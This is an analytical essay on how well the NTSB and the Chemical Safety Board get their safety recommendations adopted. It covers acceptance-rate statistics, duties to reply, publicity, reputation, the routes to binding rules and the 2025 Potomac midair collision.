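In this invented but realistic example, half of the year's recommendations failed, and the published rate fell by about a quarter of a point. Losing a full point would take almost four such years in a row. For comparison, AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported that the NTSB claimed a success rate of "almost 82 percent" when it had issued a little over 12,100 recommendations.

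The board's annual counts are more sensitive but harder to use. In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. These closures can't be compared directly with the 131 recommendations it issued that year, because most of them concern advice from earlier years, and because the board counts a recommendation once when issuing it but counts closures separately for each recipient. Of the 76 graded closures, 88 per cent were acceptable, which made it a good year, but this leaves out any recommendations that the board reconsidered, replaced or found no longer applicable.

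### What happened to the recommendations of 2015 to 2019

A better method is to take all the recommendations from a given period and see what became of them. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, did this for the 187 aviation recommendations the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. He chose those years because the board had finished all its investigations from the period. He took each recommendation's text, status and correspondence from the NTSB's public database, sorted the recommendations by the kind of risk they addressed, and used software to classify the tone of the correspondence.

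By 31 January 2025, more than five years after the last of these 187 recommendations, the NTSB had closed 118 (63 per cent) and still had 69 open. Of the closures, 80 were acceptable or better and 29 were unacceptable. The board closed the other nine because it had reconsidered four and found five no longer applicable. The acceptance rate among closed recommendations was 68 per cent, well below the 82 per cent the board publishes. Acceptable closures made up 43 per cent of all 187 recommendations.

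Recipients will still carry out some of the open recommendations. The NTSB had judged the recipient's plans acceptable in 55 cases and unacceptable in 14. The acceptance rate for the whole group would be 72 per cent if recipients carried out just those 55, and only 80 per cent if they carried out all 69.

These are aviation recommendations from five years, and 131 of them went to the FAA. If recipients in every mode of transport had done this badly since 2008, the cumulative rate would probably have fallen by a couple of percentage points. It stayed at about 82 per cent, so recipients probably did better in other modes or other years, unless the NTSB changed how it calculates the figure.

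Roggow also found that recommendations about company management, staffing or regulation made up 62 per cent of the unacceptable closures but 46 per cent of the acceptable ones. Recommendations about how people interact with equipment made up 14 and 26 per cent respectively. This fits the idea that a manufacturer will change a part more readily than a regulator will change a rule. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because Roggow was the only person classifying the recommendations and did not run statistical tests.

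### Differences between recipients

The FAA's record matters most in aviation because it receives most of the recommendations. *Up in the Air*, a joint investigation by journalists at InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center, counted 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, 1,396 of them to the FAA. The NTSB had either closed nearly a quarter of the FAA's recommendations as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash. Where the NTSB replaced a recommendation, another crash had happened before the FAA satisfied the board, though replacement does not always mean that the FAA had refused.

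In two of the recommendations in Roggow's group, the NTSB made the same requests to the FAA and to three companies that run control towers under contract. It asked them to teach controllers about recent mid-air collisions and to brief their staff on the errors involved. The companies' responses satisfied the board, but the FAA's did not. Cost seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the requests were for briefings and training material.

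The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, appears to have done much worse. It had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations, or 6 per cent, according to a journalism centre's analysis that Trains.com summarised in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). This is not an acceptance rate in the NTSB's sense, because the count doesn't separate the recommendations the FRA rejected from those it was still working on.

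The NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations at the end of September 2025. Road transport had the most, with 454, followed by aviation with 300, rail with 250, shipping with 97 and pipelines with 40. Another two covered several modes. These numbers depend partly on how many recommendations the board issued in each mode, so a high number does not by itself mean that recipients are resisting.

### How long adoption takes

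The 118 closed recommendations in Roggow's group took between 84 and 2,836 days to close, with a mean of 1,381 and a median of 1,463, or about four years. These averages understate the typical wait because they omit the 69 recommendations that were still open. The NTSB had closed only 79 of the 187 within 1,766 days, and every open recommendation was already older than that, so the median for the whole group must be longer than 1,766 days, or nearly five years.

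The NTSB can also close a recommendation well after an agency has acted on it. In 2018 it urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release. The FAA announced a ban three days later, but the board took 129 days to close the recommendation. At least for urgent requests, time to closure includes a lot of administrative processing.

At the other extreme, the NTSB first called for automatic train control in 1970. Congress required the technology on certain railways after a 2008 collision in Chatsworth, California, and those railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

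The CSB's recommendations have a similar range. In May 2026 the board asked the International Molasses Corporation to add information about dangerous temperatures to its safety data sheets for a type of sugar syrup, and it closed the request as acceptable in September. On the same day it voted on a request to the International Code Council, which writes model building and fire codes, to change its fire code. The request dates from a March 2003 report. The CSB now rates the council's response acceptable, but the recommendation is still open after 23 years.

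Because adoption is slow, an agency that has recently issued many recommendations will have a lower closure rate than one that has not. The RAIU's *Statistics*, from Ireland's railway accident investigator, avoid this problem by listing closures by year of issue. The RAIU had closed 84 of its 85 recommendations from 2008 to 2013, but only 41 of the 105 from 2019 to 2022. The later recommendations had been open for much less time, so their lower closure rate does not show that Irish railways had become less responsive to recommendations. These figures include closures for any reason, so they cannot be compared with the NTSB's 82 per cent.

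### Does a high rate show influence?

An acceptance rate of 82 per cent, even if accurate, may not mean that an agency has much influence over the organisations it advises. There are several reasons for doubt, and the boards' own records help resolve some of them better than others.

Both boards grade the results of their own advice, and the CSB reports its closure rate as a measure of its performance, so they have an obvious reason to be generous. They still record many failures, including about a quarter of the closures in Roggow's group. The NTSB also publishes its correspondence with recipients, so outsiders can judge whether the board was too lenient. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that the board closed as unacceptable that year. These publications make it harder to disguise a refusal, but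 Roggow and the journalists both relied on the board's grades rather than regrading the cases themselves.

The CSB has checked whether recipients keep recommended changes in place after it closes a recommendation. Its *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) started with 156 recommendations closed over five years and excluded 45 that recipients had not implemented. Staff sent questionnaires about 22 of the remaining 111 to only nine organisations, because a federal agency needs White House approval to survey ten or more members of the public. Eight organisations replied, and they reported that 15 of their 18 recommendations were still in effect. One of the other three had lapsed because the plant had closed. Chevron, the ninth organisation, declined to answer about its four.

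That is mildly reassuring, but the organisations assessed themselves, and the CSB did not report any site visits. The CSB nonetheless generalised from this small sample to all its recommendations. Its staff had chosen recommendations that needed continuing effort, so the result is somewhat more impressive than it would be for one-off changes.

An agency can also raise its adoption rate by recommending only what it expects to be adopted. The advocacy group PEER accused the CSB of something close to this. PEER's *Decline in Number and Scope of CSB Report Recommendations* (2018) compared investigations under Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became the board's chair in 2010, with those under Vanessa Sutherland, who took over in 2015. It left out cases that either chair had largely inherited.

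If the CSB did become more cautious, this did not obviously raise its acceptance rate, since only 67 per cent of the additional closures between 2017 and 2022 were acceptable. Many of those closures probably concerned older advice, so this is not a clean test. Better evidence against the charge is that both boards kept repeating requests that recipients had resisted, which a board that cared mainly about its score would have little reason to do. The NTSB asked for train control for decades, and the CSB has repeatedly asked OSHA for a standard on combustible dust. In Roggow's group, the NTSB was still asking the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring programmes on small charter and commuter aircraft, after repeating those requests five and six times.

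Asking for what is attainable also has some value, because advice that nobody can follow doesn't prevent accidents. But outsiders cannot see the proposals a board considered and dropped.

A recommendation counts as one whether it asks for a new line on a safety data sheet or a revision of the International Fire Code. Holloway made the same point about the NTSB's list, and added that the board may send similar requests to the railways, their trade association and two federal agencies, producing four recommendations about one problem. Four easy acceptances could then outweigh one important refusal in the count.

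Weighting recommendations by importance would require someone to decide the weights. Reporting each type separately is simpler, and the CSB's follow-up report contains enough information to attempt this. Of the 156 recommendations, 31 asked for federal, state or local regulations, and recipients had implemented 18 of them, or 58 per cent. Another 34 asked for industry guides or voluntary standards, and recipients had implemented 28, or 82 per cent. The comparison assumes that the staff used the same categories throughout. If the 18 implemented recommendations also included requests for better enforcement, which the report lists separately, the rate for regulation would be lower still. The numbers are small, but the CSB had more trouble obtaining rules than voluntary guidance, and an overall average would hide this difference, which may be the most important one in the figures.

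The hardest problem is that recipients may have intended to act anyway. The NTSB partly addresses this by coding a recommendation "reconsidered" if the recipient complied before it arrived. Roggow found that this usually explained the four reconsidered cases in his group, where the recipient had finished the work in the preceding weeks. But if a company had already planned a change and completed it a month after the recommendation, the recommendation would count as a full success.

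The same rule can also understate the board's influence. When a party to an investigation fixes a fault before the board votes, the acceptance rate does not count the repair. It also leaves out companies that read a report about someone else's accident and change their own practices. So the rate could be too high or too low as a measure of influence, and the published counts do not show which.

Measuring the effect of the recommendations would require an estimate of what recipients would have done without them, and neither board has one. The CSB acknowledged in its follow-up report that it had not designed the follow-up to measure impact, and that doing so would require baseline data on how often chemical accidents happen. The CSB has collected accident counts under its reporting rule since 2020, but a national total cannot show whether a particular recommendation prevented an explosion at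 a particular plant.

The most persuasive evidence of the board's influence probably comes from cases in which a recipient resisted for years and then did what the board had asked. In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to charter and commuter operators, and the NTSB closed a recommendation it had repeated seven times. The FAA was plainly not about to act when the board first asked, but other pressures may have moved it as much as the board's persistence did. The acceptance rate counts this case the same as the new line on the syrup maker's data sheet.

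## Why recipients listen: the duty to reply, public reports and reputation

In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require safety management systems at charter and commuter operators, and the FAA took eight years to do so. The board repeated the request after seven fatal accidents that killed 39 people in all, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. The FAA was always free to refuse, but it could not easily ignore the board, because the law required a written answer and each new crash gave the board an occasion to ask again in public. Congress and the airlines also generally accepted the board's competence as an investigator.

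The duty to reply, publicity and reputation usually work together, so it is easy to credit one with the effect of another. A legislature can require recipients to reply by statute, but an agency has to earn its reputation.

### The duty to reply

Under a duty to reply, a recipient must answer a recommendation within a set time but need not follow it. The NTSB's version is in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. The CSB's is in the Clean Air Act, and the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority* reproduces the passage.

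| | Recommendations from the NTSB | Recommendations from the CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | The Secretary of Transportation | The head of the EPA, and the Secretary of Labor on behalf of OSHA |
| Time allowed | 90 days | 180 days |
| Permitted answers | Adopt all of it, adopt part of it, or refuse | Start a rulemaking or issue orders, in full or in part, or decline |
| Timetable | The Secretary proposes one | The board may set one, and the agency must explain any departure from it |
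| Refusal of all or part | Must give detailed reasons | Must give reasons |
| Publication | The NTSB posts the recommendation and the reply online, free | The reply is open to the public on the same terms as the board's other records |

The CSB's version of the duty to reply gives regulators twice as long as the NTSB's, but it is stricter in one respect. The board can include a deadline, and even the text of a proposed rule, in its recommendation, and the EPA must then justify doing less or acting later. Under the NTSB's version, the Secretary of Transportation chooses his own timetable.

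His duty extends in practice to the regulators inside his department, including the FAA and the FRA. One of them, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), acknowledged on its website in 2013 that the law required it to respond. PHMSA's *NTSB Safety Recommendations* listed 29 open recommendations, and the NTSB had judged the agency's response to six of them unacceptable. In a separate 2002 law, Congress had told the department's pipeline officials to "fully comply" with the duty, which suggests they had not always done so.

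The Secretary must also send Congress and the NTSB a yearly report on recommendations about airlines, covering those the department has refused in the past year and those it has promised to adopt but not finished. If the department has missed a deadline it set for itself, the report must explain why.

Neither statute attaches a penalty to a late reply. In September 2002 the CSB sent OSHA recommendations about chemicals that react dangerously with one another. OSHA had not answered by 4 April 2003, about two weeks after the deadline, and EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) said it was unlikely that anyone would collect a penalty. A regulator can also meet the deadline by refusing the recommendation. The law requires it to give reasons, but they need not be good ones. It can also meet the deadline by promising to adopt the recommendation on a very long timetable.

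The duty to reply is still useful because it makes inaction harder to disguise. A regulator that disliked a recommendation could otherwise say for years that it was considering the matter. The duty requires an official to choose an answer, and a journalist or senator can quote the official's reasons after the next accident. Officials who expect to be quoted may answer more carefully, but they may also answer more vaguely.

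### Recipients that owe no answer

These duties bind only a few federal officials. Private companies, trade associations, unions and standards committees are free to ignore the recommendations they receive.

Both boards can only recommend, but they ask recipients to reply. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB requests an answer within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent. In its *Recommendations Program* policy, last revised in June 2024, the Chemical Safety Board expects every recipient to supply a plan, a timetable and a named contact. If a recipient has not replied after 90 days, the staff write again. For an urgent recommendation, the chair writes personally, and the board aims to see the work finished within six months. If the board gives up on a recipient, it may issue a public statement about the failure to act, which is the strongest sanction in the policy.

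The legal duty to reply does not seem to be the main reason that recipients act. If it were, the federal agencies that owe a reply should have a better record than the companies that don't, but the figures in the previous section suggest the opposite. The companies that run control towers satisfied the NTSB on two requests, while the FAA did not satisfy it on the same two. The CSB had more success with voluntary guidance than with regulations.

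The NTSB (2019) closed eight recommendations in July 2019, and the results fit the same pattern. Four of the recommendations were addressed to private bodies: Colonial Pipeline, Honeywell, a limousine association and an association of passenger vessel operators. All four satisfied the board, and the vessel operators' association did more than the board asked. The board judged only one response unacceptable, a federal regulator's refusal to set up continuing checks on truck drivers' fatigue programmes.

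Eight cases are too few to prove much, and the comparison is unfair to regulators because the board had asked the limousine association to promote safety briefings about seat belts, which is much easier than writing a rule. But the record suggests that a duty to reply is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance.

### Open meetings, public files and testimony

Publicity also influences recipients who have no legal duty to reply. The NTSB must post its accident reports online for free, and it places the factual reports they draw on in a public file called a docket. The federal open-meetings law also applies to the NTSB. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 11*, a majority of its members may meet privately to discuss business but not to vote, and they must afterwards publish a list of who attended and a summary of the discussion.

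The law puts some of the same pressure on the NTSB. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days until it finishes the report.

Neither board has to clear its testimony to Congress with another agency. This exemption matters most when the testimony is about a regulator in the same administration. The White House normally reviews what agencies tell Congress, and without the exemption it could soften a complaint that the FAA or the EPA had done nothing. The Clean Air Act also protects the CSB's reports from review by any federal agency or court.

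A board can also press a regulator for answers at its own meetings. In July 2013 Thomas Galassi, OSHA's director of enforcement, spoke at a public CSB meeting at the board's invitation. In *Statement of Thomas Galassi* (2013), he reminded the members that OSHA and its state partners regulated more than eight million workplaces. The CSB could not make OSHA change a rule, but it could ask for an explanation in front of people who had lost relatives in the accidents it investigated.

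### The Most Wanted List

From 1990 to the end of 2023, the NTSB's best-known publicity device was the Most Wanted List, a selection of the safety improvements it most wanted others to make. When it announced that it was ending the list, the NTSB (2023) credited the list with helping to bring about automatic train control, safer aircraft fuel tanks and laws on seat belts and child seats.

That is the board's own assessment, and it is hard to test because the board chose problems that were already prominent, and other factors also affected most of them. For example, Congress required train control only after the Chatsworth collision.

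The Most Wanted List had also become long. The 2019–2020 edition covered 267 open recommendations, more than a fifth of the roughly 1,200 that the board had open at a time. The NTSB then picked out 46 of them, the "Focused 46", that it thought recipients could complete within two years. Doubts about the board's advocacy went back further. In 2003, at the end of a meeting to update the list, the NTSB ordered a 30-day review of how well its advocacy programmes worked.

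Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said in 2023 that the list had worked well "especially in the days before social media", and that without it the board could respond faster to new issues. That is reasonable as a view about publicity, but the list also had a legal function. Under the law as of January 2024, which FindLaw reproduces, the Secretary of Transportation had to report to Congress every February on each recommendation on the list addressed to his department. He had to keep reporting until the department took final action or stated that it would take none. If no report had arrived by 1 March, the NTSB had to tell Congress.

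The Department of Transportation answered each issue on the NTSB's 2016 list, printing the NTSB's summary of the problem with its own response underneath.

Congress repealed the requirement for the February report in May 2024, less than five months after the NTSB retired the list, which had left the report with nothing to cover. The yearly report on airlines remains, but that section of the law no longer requires one on road transport, where the NTSB has the most open recommendations. The Secretary must still give the board a first answer within 90 days, but the repeal removed a regular occasion for Congress to ask what had happened after that.

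The NTSB now gives more prominence to recipients that have complied. Its monthly spotlight has featured the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying pilots. After the board studied 78 crashes in that industry, the association rewrote its safety guidelines and set up an online training centre that went beyond what the board had requested. Regulators also like to get credit. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) presented the number of recommendations it had completed as an improvement on the previous five years. The department probably publicised this because it thought the public cared whether it followed the board's advice.

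### Videos and victims' families

The CSB turns many of its investigations into narrated animations and posts them free online. For an accident like the one at Clairton, an animation can show in a few seconds how trapped water splits a valve, while a written report needs several pages and a diagram to explain it. Safety trainers and engineering teachers use the videos, so they reach people at plants that have never received a recommendation. The CSB's statistics do not include any repairs those viewers make, and view counts do not measure them either.

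Bereaved relatives add a different kind of pressure, because officials may find it harder to argue about costs and legal authority with a widow than with a board. At one CSB public meeting, a relative asked the members to grade the response to a recommendation as unacceptable "so no other family has to go through" what hers had. Another speaker, Mark Miser, had lost his brother-in-law, Shawn Boone, in a dust explosion at the Hayes Lemmerz plant. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reported that he thanked the board for helping the family understand the death and criticised a system that let politics get in the way of workers' safety.

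Families have also changed the duty to reply. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, relatives of the dead lobbied Congress for an airline safety law. It passed in August 2010 and created the Secretary's yearly report on airline recommendations. Relatives of people killed in the 2025 collision near Washington have lobbied Congress too.

The boards cannot direct campaigns by victims' families, and helping families is a separate task for them. After a fatal airline accident, the NTSB's chair must name an official as the families' point of contact and choose a charity to coordinate emotional care. But a family that wants to campaign needs to know what went wrong and who could have prevented it, and can learn both from a board's report.

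### What publicity did at OSHA

The best evidence that publicity changes how companies behave comes from a regulator, OSHA. In 2009 it adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local news outlets and trade publications whenever it proposed a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used the cutoff to estimate how the releases affected other workplaces nearby.

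Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around facilities with penalties just above the cutoff for a press release and around those with penalties just below it. A plant that owes $41,000 is probably much like one that owes $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. Comparing all places with and without press releases would have been misleading, because areas where OSHA imposes large fines may differ from other areas. OSHA had not announced the policy, so employers had little reason to adjust their behavior to it. Johnson then examined what OSHA's inspectors later found at other facilities in the same sector.

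*Regulation by shaming* (2020), published by the American Economic Association, found that after a press release about one plant, those facilities within about three miles of it had 73 per cent fewer violations. A typical OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by 48 per cent. The press release therefore reduced violations at nearby facilities about one and a half times as much as inspecting them would have.

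The effect weakened with distance but did not vanish. In slides on the study, Johnson (2022) reported that facilities within 50 kilometres improved about 75 per cent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Worker injuries also fell.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release. He told Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that the number rested on some assumptions. It depends on how many other facilities in the industry inspectors visit in the surrounding area, which he put at about 311. Inspectors also record violations only at the places they visit, so if publicity changed which plants OSHA inspected, the count could change even if no one's behaviour did. Johnson examines this problem in an appendix. The direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 210.

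The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong, and Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak. He concluded that employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, who can use bad publicity in bargaining if they are organised. A CSB report could give workers the same leverage. One would expect this to work at a plant like Clairton, where the United Steelworkers helped plan the investigation.

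But OSHA could back its publicity with penalties, and the NTSB and the CSB cannot. Johnson measured only what publicity adds to a penalty, because OSHA had fined the plants just below the cutoff almost as heavily as those just above it.

The difference could matter for three reasons. A manager who reads about a neighbour's fine learns that OSHA is active in the area and may inspect his plant next. Organised workers can threaten to call an inspector as well as a reporter. And an OSHA press release reports that a company broke the law, while the CSB often asks for precautions that no law requires, so a reluctant company can more easily justify refusing. Johnson's results make it plausible that the boards' publicity has some effect, but his 73 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how large it is.

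### Reputation

How much weight an accusation carries also depends on who makes it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the best-known account of how government agencies acquire this weight, largely from the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2011) define an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs that many different audiences hold about its "capacities, intentions, history, and mission."

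Carpenter separates four things an audience may judge about an agency: whether it gets its job done, has the necessary expertise, follows fair procedures and has decent aims. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. A good reputation also protects an agency, because politicians suffer politically if they overrule or abolish a body that the public respects.

Technical accuracy probably matters most for an accident investigator. If the NTSB blamed the wrong component, a manufacturer would spend money on a useless repair, and its engineers would doubt the next recommendation. The party system offers some protection, since the people who built the equipment can point out mistakes before the board votes. As a further check, Congress requires NTSB reports to set out the evidence behind most recommendations, including any outside studies the board used and examples of operators that already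 do what the board recommends.

A recipient has less reason to dismiss criticism as unfair if the agency talks to it first. The CSB's policy is to discuss a proposed recommendation with the recipient in confidence before the board votes. Staff must also contact a recipient before they propose to grade its response as unacceptable. But a company can use the confidential discussion to argue for a weaker recommendation, and outsiders will not know what it said.

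Restraint means claiming no more than the evidence supports. The CSB's policy is that a recommendation should normally address something that helped cause the accident and should be "only as prescriptive as necessary". The boards also leave blame to the courts. An oil company may welcome this restraint, but an environmental group may see it as timidity, and PEER made roughly that complaint about the CSB in 2018. Under the same policy, staff should concentrate on national laws, regulations and industry standards, because they reach the most plants, but all seven of the Clairton recommendations went to companies. There may be a good reason, since the board thought that OSHA's existing standard probably applied to the plant. Still, a board that avoids quarrels with regulators may keep their goodwill but damage its reputation with everyone who wants stronger rules.

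Carpenter's main example has the same limitation as Johnson's. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so a company has reasons besides respect to care what the agency thinks. His theory explains why an advisory board would guard its reputation closely, but it doesn't show how much a board could achieve with little besides its reputation.

### The Chemical Safety Board's crisis of 2014 and 2015

The CSB's reputation suffered badly under its former chair Rafael Moure-Eraso. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2012) had already audited what was holding up the board's recommendations, but the more serious complaints were about how its leaders ran the agency. At a House Oversight Committee hearing in June 2014, committee staff accused them of retaliating against whistleblowers and driving out experienced investigators while reports fell years behind. Beth Rosenberg, who had just resigned from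 the board, testified that its leaders marginalised people who disagreed with them. The EPA's inspector general, which had been fighting the CSB for documents, later found that senior CSB officials had used private email accounts for government business.

In January 2015, at a public meeting in Richmond, California, the board voted two to one to move powers from the full board to the chair. Leading members of the committee from both parties then called for Moure-Eraso's removal. He resigned in March, at the White House's request, a few months before his term was due to end. Vanessa Sutherland took over in August.

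In Carpenter's terms, the CSB's reputation for performance and fair procedure had suffered. Its critics said much less about whether its engineers had explained explosions correctly, and its technical reputation seems to have survived. In 2017 California adopted stricter refinery safety rules similar to those the CSB had urged after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, although unions and a state working group had also pressed for them. Congress kept funding the board. The White House later tried to close it, citing duplication rather than mismanagement.

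It is harder to tell whether recipients took the board's advice less seriously. Of the recommendations the CSB closed, a smaller share were closed as acceptable in the five years after January 2017 than before, which is consistent with a damaged reputation. But the CSB was also clearing old cases at the time, which could also have lowered the share, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

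## How a recommendation becomes a binding rule

An NTSB recommendation can become binding if the regulator issues an urgent order or writes an ordinary regulation, or if Congress passes an Act requiring the regulator to write one. The industry can also follow the recommendation voluntarily. Industry codes and state laws are other routes, and they matter more for the Chemical Safety Board.

| Route | Who decides | What can stop it | How long it takes |
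|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | The regulator | The regulator sees no immediate danger, or an order cannot fix the problem | Days |
| Ordinary rulemaking | The regulator, its parent department and the White House | Cost, other priorities, industry objections, a lawsuit | Years |
| Act of Congress | Both chambers and the President, then the regulator | A lost vote, a rival bill, a veto, a missed deadline | Weeks to years for the Act, then years for the rule |
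| Voluntary adoption | Each company | Expense, or competitors who do nothing | Anything from days to never |

### Urgent orders

The FAA's main tool for urgent action is the airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to everyone who operates a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. The FAA may issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other products of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but it can skip this in an emergency. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, before the NTSB had recommended anything.

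An FAA airworthiness directive deals with a fault in a product, so it would be the wrong tool for limiting pilots' working hours or requiring new equipment across the whole fleet. The FAA also decides alone whether a risk is tolerable.

### Ordinary rulemaking and the cost-benefit test

For most other changes the FAA has to write a regulation. It drafts a proposal with an economic analysis, publishes it, takes public comments, revises the text and publishes a final rule. The Department of Transportation and the White House review significant rules before each publication. Opponents can then challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court, and operators usually get several years to comply. A proposal can stall at any of these stages without anyone formally rejecting it.

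Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, tells agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. To compare the two, the Department of Transportation puts a value of roughly $13 million on preventing one death. Suppose a rule would prevent one accident that kills 67 people every 20 years:

67 deaths × $13 million ÷ 20 years = about $44 million a year

If the rule cost operators much more than $44 million a year, the FAA would have trouble justifying it on those deaths alone. The accident frequency here is invented, and a real analysis would also count injuries and wrecked aircraft and discount future benefits. But the result depends heavily on the expected frequency, which is hard to estimate for rare accidents.

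The NTSB does not have to apply this test. It can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident, so the FAA can reject a recommendation without disputing any of the board's findings. A refusal may therefore reflect the agencies' different legal duties more than timidity or industry pressure.

The cost-benefit test also helps explain why rules tend to follow disasters. Analysts estimate future accidents largely from past ones, so a rule against a hazard that has killed few people recently appears to have little benefit. After a major crash, the estimated benefit rises, and a rule requiring the same equipment at the same price can pass a test it would have failed the year before.

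### When Congress compels a rule

Congress can order a regulator to write a rule even if the rule's costs exceed its benefits. The Act usually settles whether there will be a rule and leaves many of the details to the regulator that drafts it. How much the Act leaves open depends on its wording. Congress can tell an agency to "initiate" a rulemaking, which obliges it to start, or to issue a final rule by a certain date.

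The agency may still miss the deadline. Congress can guard against this by writing a default into the Act that takes effect if the agency issues no rule, but it does not always do so.

### Voluntary adoption

Companies often follow advice that is cheap to carry out or clearly in their interest. They are less likely to install a device that is expensive or that works well only if most others have it too.

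When two people transmit on the same radio frequency at once, part of a message can be blocked. After a petition in 1984, the FAA wrote a technical standard for equipment that detects this, but did not require anyone to install it. Only one manufacturer has obtained approval under the standard since 1994, according to Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board chair's testimony to Congress. A related standard, for equipment that prevents a radio from transmitting by accident, was popular with manufacturers. In 2012 the FAA gave notice that it intended to cancel the first standard, partly because so few companies had used it. It withdrew that notice in July 2025, after a blocked message preceded the worst American air disaster in more than 23 years.

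### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was descending towards Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. They collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, and everyone on both aircraft died.

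A helicopter flying at the route's recommended maximum of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway, and less if it strayed west. Controllers relied on "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. The controller told the crew to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The NTSB concluded that the crew never knew a collision was coming.

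The FAA already had data on the danger. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes came within 500 feet of helicopters on the two routes near the airport 348 times. FAA rules required an annual review of such routes, but the agency could not produce records of any review of the Washington chart. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army.

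### What ADS-B In would have added

The jet received a warning from TCAS, a system that Congress required on airliners after a 1986 midair collision over Cerritos, California. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out which ones are getting too close. The first alert is a prompt to look for traffic, and the second is an instruction to climb or descend. But TCAS suppresses the second alert below 900 feet during a descent, because it would go off too often during normal flying near airports.

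The first alert sounded 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was at about 450 feet. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that alert alone, and both pilots were busy lining up with the runway. For the first nine of those seconds, they probably could not distinguish the helicopter's lights from those of the city behind it.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) has two parts. ADS-B Out determines an aircraft's position by satellite and broadcasts it. The FAA has required this in busy airspace since January 2020, with exceptions for sensitive military flights. ADS-B In receives the broadcasts and shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. It can also give a spoken warning of their direction, distance and height. The FAA does not require ADS-B In, and the jet did not have it.

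The NTSB simulated how such a system would have performed. The first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending," would have come 59 seconds before the collision (NTSB, 2026), and a second would have come at 35 seconds. The helicopter's crew could have had 48 seconds of warning, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

With the extra 40 seconds, the jet's pilots would have known where to look for the helicopter and had time to question the controller or abandon the landing, though they might still not have seen it against the city lights. The helicopter's crew, who apparently did not know where the jet was, might have benefited even more.

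The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out that night. Radar was tracking it, and ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In, but the NTSB noted that the technology works best when every aircraft broadcasts. The campaign for ADS-B In therefore also became an argument about military exemptions.

### Seventeen years of requests

The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The FAA was then preparing its rule on ADS-B Out, which it issued in 2010 without requiring ADS-B In.

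In 2012, Congress told the FAA to begin a rulemaking that would have required aircraft in the most congested airspace to have ADS-B In by 2020, but no such requirement followed. This is one reason it mattered, in the later argument over a bill, whether the bill ordered the FAA to start a rule or to finish one.

In 2019 two sightseeing floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. In response, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2021 to require both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) recounts. The FAA agreed that traffic alerts "contribute to aviation safety" but declined to write a rule, according to Airways. By 2024 its position was that it would "not pursue any additional ADS-B requirements at this time".

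### What the FAA could change without a new rule

The FAA acted much faster on the helicopter route. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations, asking the FAA to close part of the route when jets were using the crossing runway and to find another route for helicopters. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The NTSB closed the first recommendation because the FAA had done more than it asked.

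The FAA could do this because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines. It did not need a vote in Congress or have to make thousands of owners buy anything. It also faced little commercial opposition, since the route served mainly military, police and medical helicopters.

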